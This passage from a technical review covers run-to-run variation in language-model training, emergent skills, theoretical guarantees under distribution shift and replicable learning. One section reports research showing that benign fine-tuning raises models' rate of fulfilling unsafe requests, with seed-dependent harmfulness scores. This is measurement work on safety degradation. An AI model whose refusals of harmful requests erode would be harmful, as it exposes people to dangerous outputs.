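Some runs acquire a skill that others trained in the same way lack entirely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. This is a small shift, because a person who can add 35-digit numbers can also add slightly longer ones.

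The smallest models never solved the longer sums. Models with one layer failed on them despite perfect accuracy on sums of the lengths in their training data. With enough layers, the runs at many sizes formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on 40-digit sums and the other with low. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew further.

An invented example shows how this can mislead someone who looks at only one run per size. Suppose that at one size, 40% of runs score 90% on a task and the rest score 5%, while at the next size up, 60% score 90%. The average rises from 39% to 56%, though no run scores near either figure. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has these chances:

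- 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the skill appear in the larger model
- 48% of seeing no change
- 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of seeing the skill disappear in the larger model

Three runs at the smaller size have a 22% chance (0.6³) of all failing, which could suggest that a model of that size can't learn the skill.

This bears on a dispute about emergent capabilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Some researchers think a model needs a certain size to learn them. Others attribute the jumps to strict scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the exact answer. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly, and still found two clusters. They conclude that a model does need some minimum size to learn a skill, but that above that size the probability of learning it rises gradually. A sudden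 jump between two sizes may therefore come from comparing an unlucky run with a lucky one.

They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models from Alibaba. To avoid pretraining it many times, they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the accuracies of the copies with half a billion weights fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the copies near 0% had mostly failed to give answers in the required form.

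Copies with 1.5 billion weights all scored around 25% or higher on the same mixture. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger copies for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two, so size wasn't the only difference. All 80 copies shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment only approximates independent pretraining.

### How a skill can appear suddenly

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to each earlier position and takes more information from those with higher weights. These weights form an attention pattern, which is sparse if a few positions get most of the weight.

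In one task, a PolyPythias model was given a sequence of numbers, followed by the same sequence without its last number, and had to predict the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

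To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the network from just before the jump and gave its attention heads the patterns from the copy just after it. They did this one head at a time, then for the 16 most influential heads together. Changing only those 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The task required two kinds of head, one that attended to the previous number and another that attended to the number to copy. The recovery might be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because the researchers selected the heads using the same prompt on which they measured it.

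They then built an artificial task to show why learning can stall. The model receives 16 random bits, and every bit of its output depends on three of them. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only two of the right three bits does no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and finding only some of the right bits does not improve the model's accuracy.

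During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped abruptly as attention heads began attending to the right bits for one output. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention weights toward the right positions, the model learned the task almost at once.

This makes it plausible that some of the small PolyPythias models would have learned the repetition task with more training. It doesn't explain why a model learns a pattern earlier with one seed than with another.

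### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, even if the fine-tuning examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general collections of instructions and answers, training five models for each combination. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests. Another language model judged whether each request was fulfilled, and the harmfulness score is the share that were.

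Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data.

The models in that comparison chose their words partly at random, which adds noise to the scores. If each of the 440 answers independently had a 78% chance of being harmful, a model's score would have a standard deviation of

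√(0.78 × 0.22 / 440) ≈ 0.02,

and the highest and lowest of five models would differ by about 0.05 on average. The observed gap is nearly twice that. But it is also the widest among 20 settings (two models, two datasets and five stages of training), so chance may account for part of it. A developer who compared two fine-tuning methods with one run of each could still mistake a difference of this size for a safety improvement.

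Chang and colleagues studied 150 language models and found that the pretraining run had a larger effect than the pretraining data on which test prompts a safety-trained model refused.

### Evidence from larger models

The models in these repeated-pretraining studies have at most about a billion weights, far fewer than many commercial models. Zhao and colleagues note that training many seeds is prohibitively expensive at large scales, but they cite 2024 work by Madaan and colleagues as evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can vary between runs at larger scales too.

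In PolyPythias, the larger models agreed more with one another and learned the repetition task more reliably. If that trend continues, commercial models should vary less on skills that are hard for small models. But larger models can also learn harder skills, and the seed may determine whether they learn the hardest skills they are capable of learning.

For models with tens of billions of weights, the evidence here comes from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where all runs start from the same pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights to write programs. They trained three seeds with each of three rewards, which differed in how large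 the inputs were that a program had to work on.

The results were consistent between seeds. With one version of the reward, the models solved 61.7% of the problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With the strictest version, they solved 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but it was no more than about half a point with all three rewards, which together make a true value much above one point unlikely. A smaller model with 7 billion weights varied by about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

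The kinds of failure varied more than the overall score. On hard problems, 49.0% of the programs written by models trained with the strictest reward gave wrong answers or crashed, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds. Another 8.7% were too slow or used too much memory, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a much larger spread when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. The models had 21 to 36 billion weights but used only about 4 billion for each token. The researchers trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on Greek reasoning questions.

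The weakest run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and did much worse on logic questions. Yet all three runs reasoned in Greek equally consistently, so the fine-tuning reliably taught the intended behaviour. This study and the programming study differ in their models, training methods and tests, so comparing them can't show why one set of runs was so much more consistent.

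Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between training methods, all of them smaller than the 7.7 points that separated these seeds. They then worked out how many runs of each method a fair comparison would need. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level, when runs have a standard deviation of σ, the number is about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)².

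With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. These numbers are rough because their σ comes from only three runs.

### A collapse that three seeds share

Whether reinforcement learning fails sometimes depends very little on the seed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of speeding up training. Some processors generate answers with a copy of the model, while others update the model itself. The copy receives the new weights only after a fixed number of updates, so in between the model learns from an outdated version's answers. If the copy is too old or the learning rate too high, the reward can rise for a while and then suddenly collapse.

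Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with three seeds at each of four learning rates, refreshing the copy every 32 updates. All three seeds gave the same result every time:

| Learning rate | First refreshed copy to collapse | Updates by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 1st | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2nd | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5th | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10th | 320 |

The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in each row. At four lower rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, none of the seeds collapsed within 500 updates.

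The researchers could time each collapse only to within 32 updates. At the highest rate, the results therefore show only that all three seeds failed in the first 32 updates. At the lowest rate in the table, the seeds' failure times agreed to within about 10%.

Song and colleagues attribute the regularity to a steady drift. If outdated answers keep pushing the weights in one direction, the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the number of updates, t. Random differences between seeds partly cancel, so their effect grows only with √t and shrinks relative to the drift as 1/√t. After 320 updates, 1/√t is about 6%, which corresponds to about 18 of the 320 updates. Differences of that size would often go unnoticed when the copy changes only every 32 updates. Song and colleagues did not directly test whether the drift keeps its direction, so this part of the explanation remains a model.

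Changing the seed wouldn't prevent this collapse, because the training recipe causes it, and lowering the learning rate may only delay it. In the main experiments, runs stayed stable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between refreshes of the copy was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. A developer who refreshes the copy half as often would therefore need to roughly halve the learning rate to keep training stable.

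## What theory guarantees about accuracy under shift

Testing several retrained models on one new kind of data doesn't show how another training run will perform on images from a different camera. A theorem could cover untested cases, as Hoeffding's inequality does for new examples from the original source. Theorists have also proved guarantees for data from other sources, but each requires some knowledge of the new data or its correct labels.

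### How far the error can move

The simplest guarantee uses the total variation distance between the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event B:

TV(P, Q) = max over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

"The model gets the answer wrong" is one such event. Its probability is R_P(f) under P and R_Q(f) under Q, so

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

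This holds for any model, however it works inside.

Suppose a rare skin condition makes up 1% of the pictures in the training data and 11% at a new clinic, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.10, so a model with a 5% error rate on the training distribution has an error rate of at most 15% at the clinic.

The error usually rises by less than the worst case of 10 points. If the model is wrong on a share s of the rare group and a share r of the other pictures, its error rises by 0.10 × (s − r), which reaches 10 points only if the model gets the whole group wrong and everything else right. If it gets 30% of the group wrong, its error rises from 5% to about 7.5%. A held-out set of 10,000 pictures would contain about 100 from the group, enough to estimate s to within 14 points and the rise to within about 1.4. A developer who knows which group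 has grown can therefore estimate the rise much more tightly than the worst-case bound does.

A new camera changes nearly every pixel, so the distance may be close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) add in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate this distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs have no picture in common even if they come from the same camera, so comparing them directly would give the maximum distance whether or not the camera had changed.

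### Distance as the models see it

Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that ignores any difference the models can't respond to. Let H be the set of models that training could return, such as every setting of a network's weights. Take any two models in H and measure how often they disagree on old data and on new data. The distance D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models. (It is half of what the paper calls the HΔH-divergence.) For every model f in H,

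R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ.

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest value of R_P(g) + R_Q(g) that any single model g in H achieves. A small λ means that at least one model in H does well on both kinds of data, though training may not have found it.

The proof takes three steps. Let g be the model with the best joint error.

1. If f is wrong on a new example, either g is wrong on it too or the two models disagree. So R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(g) plus their rate of disagreement on new data.
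2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on old data.
3. On old data, f and g can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(g).

Adding these up gives the bound.

D can be much smaller than the total variation distance, as an invented blood test shows. The old laboratory's machine reports only even numbers from 0 to 98, and the new one only odd numbers from 1 to 99, each equally often. Patients with a result of 60 or more are ill at both laboratories. The total variation distance is 1, because the machines never report the same number. But suppose every model in H is a threshold that calls patients ill if their result is at or above some number. Two thresholds disagree only on the patients between them, and the share of patients in any such interval differs between the laboratories by at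 most one number in 50, so D is 0.02. The threshold at 60 makes no mistakes at either laboratory, so λ is zero.

If training returns a threshold of 62, the model misses the old patients at 60, an error rate of 2%. The bound for the new laboratory is 2% + 2% + 0, or 4%. The actual error rate there is 2%, because the model misses the patients at 61.

### What it takes to measure the distance

D doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues describe how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, where higher accuracy means a larger distance.

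Estimating D from m unlabelled examples of each kind adds a term to the bound:

4 · √((2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

Here δ is the accepted chance of a misleading sample, and V is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of points that the models in H can label in every possible way. V is 3 for straight lines in the plane. With V = 10, 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 57 percentage points. Reducing the term to one point takes about 60 million examples. If V were a million, which is modest for a deep network, that would take about 10 trillion examples.

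Flexible models can also make D itself very large. If H contains a network that tells two hospitals' X-rays apart as well as the one Zech and colleagues trained, D is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. Yet their pneumonia networks, each trained at one hospital, ranked patients at the other much better than chance. The bound was still true, but it would not have helped predict that result.

### Why nobody can check the last term without labels

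In the blood test example, suppose the old laboratory's results are all even numbers and its patients are all healthy. The developer also has odd-numbered results from the new laboratory, but no diagnoses for them. If the new patients are all healthy too, a threshold above 99 classifies everyone correctly and λ is zero. If they are all ill, the best single threshold has a joint error of 0.98, so λ is 0.98. The developer has the same data in both cases, so no calculation on those data can determine λ.

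Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) call λ the non-estimable term in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, and quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled new data. But anyone with a random sample of labelled new data can test the model on it, which is easier than estimating λ because that requires a search over every model in H. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining when a model can survive a shift than for certifying that a particular model will.

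### Two impossibility theorems

Many methods assume covariate shift, in which the right answer for any given input stays the same. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved that this assumption doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new data, even if one of D and λ is also small. The theorems apply to every algorithm that receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data.

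The blood test with odd and even numbers shows why a small D isn't enough. No number occurs at both laboratories, so the labelling never contradicts itself, whatever the new patients' diagnoses are. D is only 0.02. Whatever model an algorithm returns, suppose it calls a share q of the new patients ill. Its error rate is q if they are all healthy and 1 − q if they are all ill. At least one of these is 50% or more, and the algorithm can't know which case it is in. (Redko and colleagues describe a version of this construction with alternating points on a line.)

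For the other theorem, suppose the old laboratory's results all lie below 50, the new laboratory's all lie above 50, and every old patient is healthy. A threshold above the highest result makes no mistakes on either group if the new patients are healthy too, and a threshold at 50 makes none if they are ill. So λ is zero and the labelling is consistent in both cases, but the algorithm still has no data to distinguish them. This time D is 1, because the two thresholds agree on all the old patients and disagree on all the new ones.

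If D and λ are both small, the bound ensures that a model with low error on old data also has low error on new data. This guarantee does not require the covariate shift assumption, which provides no information about inputs that never occurred in the old data, where a model is most likely to fail.

The same problem affects reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to the training examples that look most like the new data. In an example adapted from Redko and colleagues, old patients have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those between 70 and 90 are ill. The best threshold is 70, which misclassifies the 10% of patients above 90. All the new patients score above 90. Reweighting trains the algorithm only on old patients in that range, who were healthy, so it classifies every new patient as healthy. This reduces the error rate from 100% to zero if the new patients are healthy,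 but raises it from zero to 100% if they are ill.

The harmful case is a concept shift and therefore not a small one, but the developer can't rule it out from the scores alone.

Unlabelled data can still help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes settings in which a learner with unlabelled examples from the new distribution needs only as many labelled examples from the old one as ordinary learning requires. However, the total number of examples needed, labelled and unlabelled together, can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

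### Assuming that a common feature exists

Many models do well on data that is very far from their training data under these distances. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) therefore assumes that some feature map, a way of describing the inputs, places every new example close to training examples with the same correct answer. A classifier that uses this map can then copy the answers of the nearest training examples. The learner has to find the map among several candidates.

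How much data this takes depends on which candidates the data can rule out. Take a model that has to tell cows from camels, using either the animal's shape or the background:

- If the training photographs show both animals on all kinds of ground, the background predicts the answer badly. Labelled old data are enough to rule it out.
- If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, both features work. If the new photographs are all taken on snow, unlabelled new data rule out the background, because no old background resembles it.
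- If the new photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass, both features match the new pictures to old ones but give opposite answers. Only labels can settle which is right.

For the first two situations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved conditions that are necessary and sufficient, given enough data. In the third, relatively few labels may be enough, because the learner only has to choose between candidate feature maps. This explains how a model can succeed even when its old and new data barely overlap. But the guarantee depends on a suitable feature map being among the candidates, and the developer usually has no proof of that.

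### A small shift that harms one run

The cow and camel example is also a case of underspecification, since the old data don't determine which feature a model should use. The bounds above apply to each run separately, so we can't use them to tell how differently two runs might respond to the same shift. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this in a random-feature model, a simple network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training fits only the output layer. Networks with different hidden layers can have nearly the same in-distribution risk. Yet for a given network, there is a small shift that greatly increases its risk while barely changing the risk of the others.

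A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every run learns the right rule but also keeps a slight dependence on 1,000 irrelevant features:

f_k(x) = right answer + 0.1 · (v_k · z).

Here z is the vector of irrelevant features, which are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The seed of run k determines v_k, a random unit vector. Every run has an expected squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, so an ordinary test can't tell the runs apart.

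Now move all the inputs by √2 in the direction v₁. The expected squared error of run k becomes

0.01 · (1 + 2(v₁ · v_k)²).

For run 1, v₁ · v₁ is 1, so its error triples to 0.03. For two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average of (v₁ · v_k)² is 1/1,000, so the error of the other runs rises only to about 0.01002. The shift is less than a twentieth of the typical length of z, which is √1,000, or about 32. The total variation distance is still 0.52, although the error of nearly all the runs barely changes.

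Miller and colleagues explained the straight lines in their plots by assuming that the shift was unrelated to the classifier. The random-feature result concerns a shift chosen to match one network's weakness. It proves that networks with equal test scores can respond very differently to a small shift, but it doesn't prove that ordinary changes of camera often cause such differences.

### Allowing the learner to refuse

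The impossibility theorems assume that an algorithm must return a model for whatever new data it receives. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let it refuse. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. It then either rejects the new data or accepts them and returns a model. In the simplest version, some rule in a known class gives the right answer to every old and new input. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

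- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the model's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that avoids returning a bad model by always refusing. But it applies only when the inputs haven't changed, so a learner may meet both conditions and still reject every new camera, including those on which the model would have worked well.

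For example, suppose a straight line through the origin separates two classes, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree either way. The remaining candidate lines then agree about every point outside two narrow wedges, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees. If the training inputs are spread evenly over all directions, 1.1% of them fall inside the wedges. The learner computes the same share for the new inputs. If it is still about 1%, no remaining candidate can be wrong about much more than 1% of the new inputs. If it is 20%, the learner rejects. It needs no new labels because it assumes that one of the candidates is right about both the training data and the new data.

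### Comparing moments

Klivans and colleagues' more general method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. The mean of an input is a moment of degree 1, and the average of its square, or of the product of two inputs, is a moment of degree 2. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate all moments of the new inputs up to some degree k.
2. Reject if any of them differs too much from the corresponding moment of the training distribution.
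3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the labelled training data and use its sign as the yes-or-no answer.

Moment matching works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, whose average depends only on the distribution's moments. Take the polynomials x and 0.5x. Their squared difference is 0.25x², which averages 0.25 if x follows a standard bell curve. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average of x² is still 1, so the average squared difference is still 0.25. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 1, but a test of degree 2 would accept the change, which is right for these two polynomials. A test of degree 4 would reject it, because the average of x⁴ falls from 3 to 1.

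Because a yes-or-no rule usually isn't a low-degree polynomial, Klivans and colleagues look for two polynomials that enclose it, one never above it and the other never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the training distribution. If the moments match, the gap is also small on the new data, and since the rule always lies between the two polynomials, both still approximate it well there.

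They obtained the following running times, where d is the number of inputs and ε the permitted error:

| Rule to learn | Assumed distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One straight boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve), centred and scaled | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| One straight boundary anywhere, labels free of errors | Standard bell curve in every direction | d to a power proportional to log(1/ε) |
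| Decision tree of size s | Every combination of −1 and 1 equally likely | d to a power proportional to log(s/ε) |

These are strong assumptions about the training inputs, and photographs satisfy none of them. The number of moments also grows quickly with the size of each input. There are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to four for inputs of 100 numbers, and about 3.7 trillion for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each.

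If no single rule labels all the training and new data correctly, the error on new data is guaranteed to be at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The test examines only inputs, so it can't detect whether their correct labels have changed.

### A result for neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to networks that predict a number. They measure error as the square root of the average squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. If their algorithm accepts, the error on the new data is, with high probability, at most

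best training error in the class + λ + ε,

where λ is again the smallest sum of old and new errors that one network in the class can achieve.

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1), the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the labels and 1/ε. The result makes no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs. It does require the following:

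- The training inputs lie within a fixed distance of the origin.
- The training distribution is hypercontractive, which roughly means that a few rare inputs can't dominate the average of a polynomial.
- The network's weights and other relevant parameters have fixed limits.
- The right answers to both old and new inputs have a known limit.

A weaker condition on the size of the answers is also sufficient, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that some condition on the new answers is necessary.

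Their test also compares averages of products of features, but it chooses the features using both the old and the new inputs. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel lets the algorithm compare these averages without listing every product, so it avoids the trillions of moments in the CIFAR-10 example.

Deeper networks take longer. For a general class of networks with smooth enough units, the running time contains a factor of about

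2^(k^1.5 · 2^(t−1) / ε),

where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 2 to the power 40,000. Networks of sigmoid units have a much better bound, but it too grows with depth.

The algorithm also departs from ordinary practice by fitting a kernel-based polynomial to the data instead of adjusting a network's weights by gradient descent. The theorem therefore shows that one can learn a predictor that performs as well as the best small network and certify it under shift, but not that one can certify a network already trained in the usual way.

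### Rules that are harder to certify than to learn

For some classes, certifying a model under shift takes far more time than learning it without shift. Klivans and colleagues proved this for monotone functions and convex sets. Monotone functions are yes-or-no rules in which raising an input never turns a yes into a no. Convex sets are regions that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Ordinary learning algorithms for both take roughly 2^√d time for a fixed level of error, where d is the number of inputs. Any learner that meets the soundness and completeness conditions needs time that grows exponentially in d itself. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and smaller factors, this is the difference between 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

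A medical example suggests why monotone functions are difficult. Suppose a diagnosis depends on 200 symptoms, each present in half of patients, and adding a symptom never changes the diagnosis from ill to healthy. One patient's diagnosis can determine another's only if one has all the other's symptoms. For two random patients, the chance is about 2 × 0.75²⁰⁰, or 2 in 10²⁵.

Now suppose that a new hospital's patients all have symptom combinations from a fixed list of a billion, chosen at random. Almost certainly, no combination on the list contains another, so any set of diagnoses for the list is consistent with a monotone rule. The list is also such a tiny share of the 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations that almost certainly no training patient has a combination on it. But a thousand patients from the new hospital would look just like a thousand from the old one, because a sample that small, drawn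 from a billion combinations, rarely contains a repeat. A complete learner must therefore accept the new patients and predict their diagnoses, about which its training data contain practically no information.

### Certificates for shifts of a stated size

If we can state the size of a shift in advance, we can calculate an upper bound on the error without seeing any new data. Measuring the shift by total variation distance gives one such bound, though other distances suit some shifts better.

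The Wasserstein distance, W, measures how far one would have to move the old examples, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. It suits changes that alter every input slightly, such as a change in brightness. Pair each old example with its moved version, and suppose that the right answer stays the same. If moving an input by one unit can change the model's expected loss by at most L, then

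R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L · W.

An ordinary classifier has no useful L, because its answer can switch abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. Adding random noise to each input before classifying it solves this. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong answer changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. With σ = 0.5 and W = 0.1, the error can rise by at most 8 percentage points. The noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary data, and R_P in the formula must be the error measured with the noise.

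But distances add up over the pixels of an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture moves it by 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. A person would hardly notice the picture getting brighter, but the same certificate allows the error to rise by 44 points. A picture taken with a different camera from another angle would be much further from the original.

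The Hellinger distance, H, instead compares how often each example occurs in the two distributions:

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) · Q(z)),

with the sum taken over all possible examples z. Dividing the examples into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong can't increase this distance, so

√(R_P · R_Q) + √((1 − R_P)(1 − R_Q)) ≥ 1 − H².

The certified error is the largest R_Q that satisfies this inequality. Computing it requires no information about the model except its error rate on old data, so it works for any network.

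For the skin condition that grows from 1% to 11% of pictures, H² is about 0.028. The two certificates then compare as follows:

| Error on old data | Limit from total variation | Limit from Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 15% | 20% |

The Hellinger certificate is tighter when the model makes few mistakes on old data, because it limits how much more common a rare event can become. At a 1% error rate on old data, the two limits are equal, and a model that fails on exactly the rare group would reach them. A developer who knows both distances can use the lower limit.

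### Who supplies the distance

A certificate holds only if the real shift is no larger than the stated one, so someone has to know how large the real shift is. A clinic can count how many of its patients have the rare condition. If nothing else has changed, that count gives the size of the shift and the certificate applies. When the shift comes from a new camera, there is no comparable quantity to measure.

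Estimating the distance between the old and new distributions from new data is often no easier than the original problem. Klivans and colleagues note that, even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The total variation and Hellinger certificates also count changes in the correct labels as part of the shift, and these changes can't be observed directly in unlabelled data.

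Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that robustness guarantees may depend on a threat model, which describes the changes an attacker is allowed to make, and that natural shift doesn't imply such a model. For example, an engineer can defend against every change of up to 0.1 units, but images from the next hospital's scanner may differ by more than that.

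A developer can still use a certificate in reverse, starting from the highest acceptable error rate and calculating how large a shift would keep the model within it. If the skin model has an error of 5% and the clinic can accept 8%, the total variation bound guarantees this for any shift of up to 0.03. An increase in the rare condition from 1% to 4% of patients would be a shift of that size. The clinic could monitor that share and have the model tested again when it passes 4%, but this would not detect a change of camera.

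## What theory guarantees about getting the same model twice

A certificate covers one finished model. After retraining, developers have to certify and test the new model separately, unless they know that training will return the same model. Identical models give the same answers on every input, including pictures from a camera that wasn't used to collect the training data. A guarantee of identical models would therefore remove the run-to-run variation in loss under distribution shift, though the shared answers could still be wrong.

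### Repeating a computation and replicating a result

With the same data, the same seed and deterministic software, a developer can repeat a training run exactly. This checks the computation, but a scientist who replicates a study collects new data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, turned that stricter requirement into a property of algorithms. Let A(S; r) be the model that algorithm A returns from the sample S and the random choices r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every data distribution,

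P[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are two independent samples from that distribution. With ρ = 0.01, two teams that use the same random choices on fresh data get exactly the same model at least 99% of the time. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model passes this test perfectly, so the definition is useful only together with a requirement of accuracy.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* that the random choices r correspond to the random seed in practice. If one team publishes its procedure and its seed, another can verify the result on new data. But two teams with different seeds may still get different models, because replicability removes the influence of the particular sample but leaves the choice of seed arbitrary.

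### Rounding to a randomly placed grid

The simplest example is estimating how often a coin lands heads. Two teams toss the same coin and get estimates of 0.646 and 0.656. If both round to the nearest tenth, one reports 0.6 and the other 0.7. A different fixed rounding grid would help with this coin but fail for a coin whose heads rate is near one of the new grid's rounding boundaries.

Impagliazzo and colleagues place the grid at random, using the shared seed. Suppose its cells are 0.1 wide and each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate. The teams disagree only if a boundary falls between their estimates. If the estimates are 0.01 apart, this happens with probability 0.01/0.1, or one in ten, whatever the coin's true bias.

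This makes the estimates less accurate and requires more data. Rounding moves an estimate by up to 0.05. For a fair coin, two estimates differ by 0.01 on average if each team makes about 3,200 tosses. The reported value is then usually within 0.067 of the truth. A team that didn't care about replication could get the same accuracy with about 210 tosses. To reduce the disagreement to one in a hundred, the teams could make the cells ten times wider, but a single cell would then cover every possible coin. They could instead bring their estimates ten times closer together, which takes 100 times as many tosses.

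This growth is unavoidable. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a replicable algorithm needs a number of tosses proportional to 1/(τ²ρ²) to tell a coin with a bias of at least ½ + τ from one with a bias of at most ½ − τ, compared with 1/τ² for an ordinary algorithm.

The same rounding works for any algorithm that uses its data only through averages. They also found a replicable way to learn a flat boundary between two classes, provided the boundary has an empty margin around it. Their bound on the data needed grows by a factor of about 350 each time the margin halves.

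Rounding helps only if the two results are already close. A tiny change at the start of training can leave a deep network with quite different weights, so rounding finely enough to preserve what the network has learned would usually still leave the two runs with different weights.

### Without a shared seed

Teams that don't share a seed can't achieve this even for one coin. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 tosses and, for every coin, returns one particular estimate at least two-thirds of the time. Take two coins whose biases differ by 0.0001. The total variation distance between their sets of 1,000 tosses is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1, so the first coin's usual estimate must appear for the second coin at least about 57% of the time. The second coin's own usual estimate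 appears at least two-thirds of the time. These two frequencies add up to more than 100%, so the two estimates must be the same.

The same holds for each coin after that. After 2,000 such steps, the algorithm gives the same estimate for a coin with bias 0.4 and one with bias 0.6, so it is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

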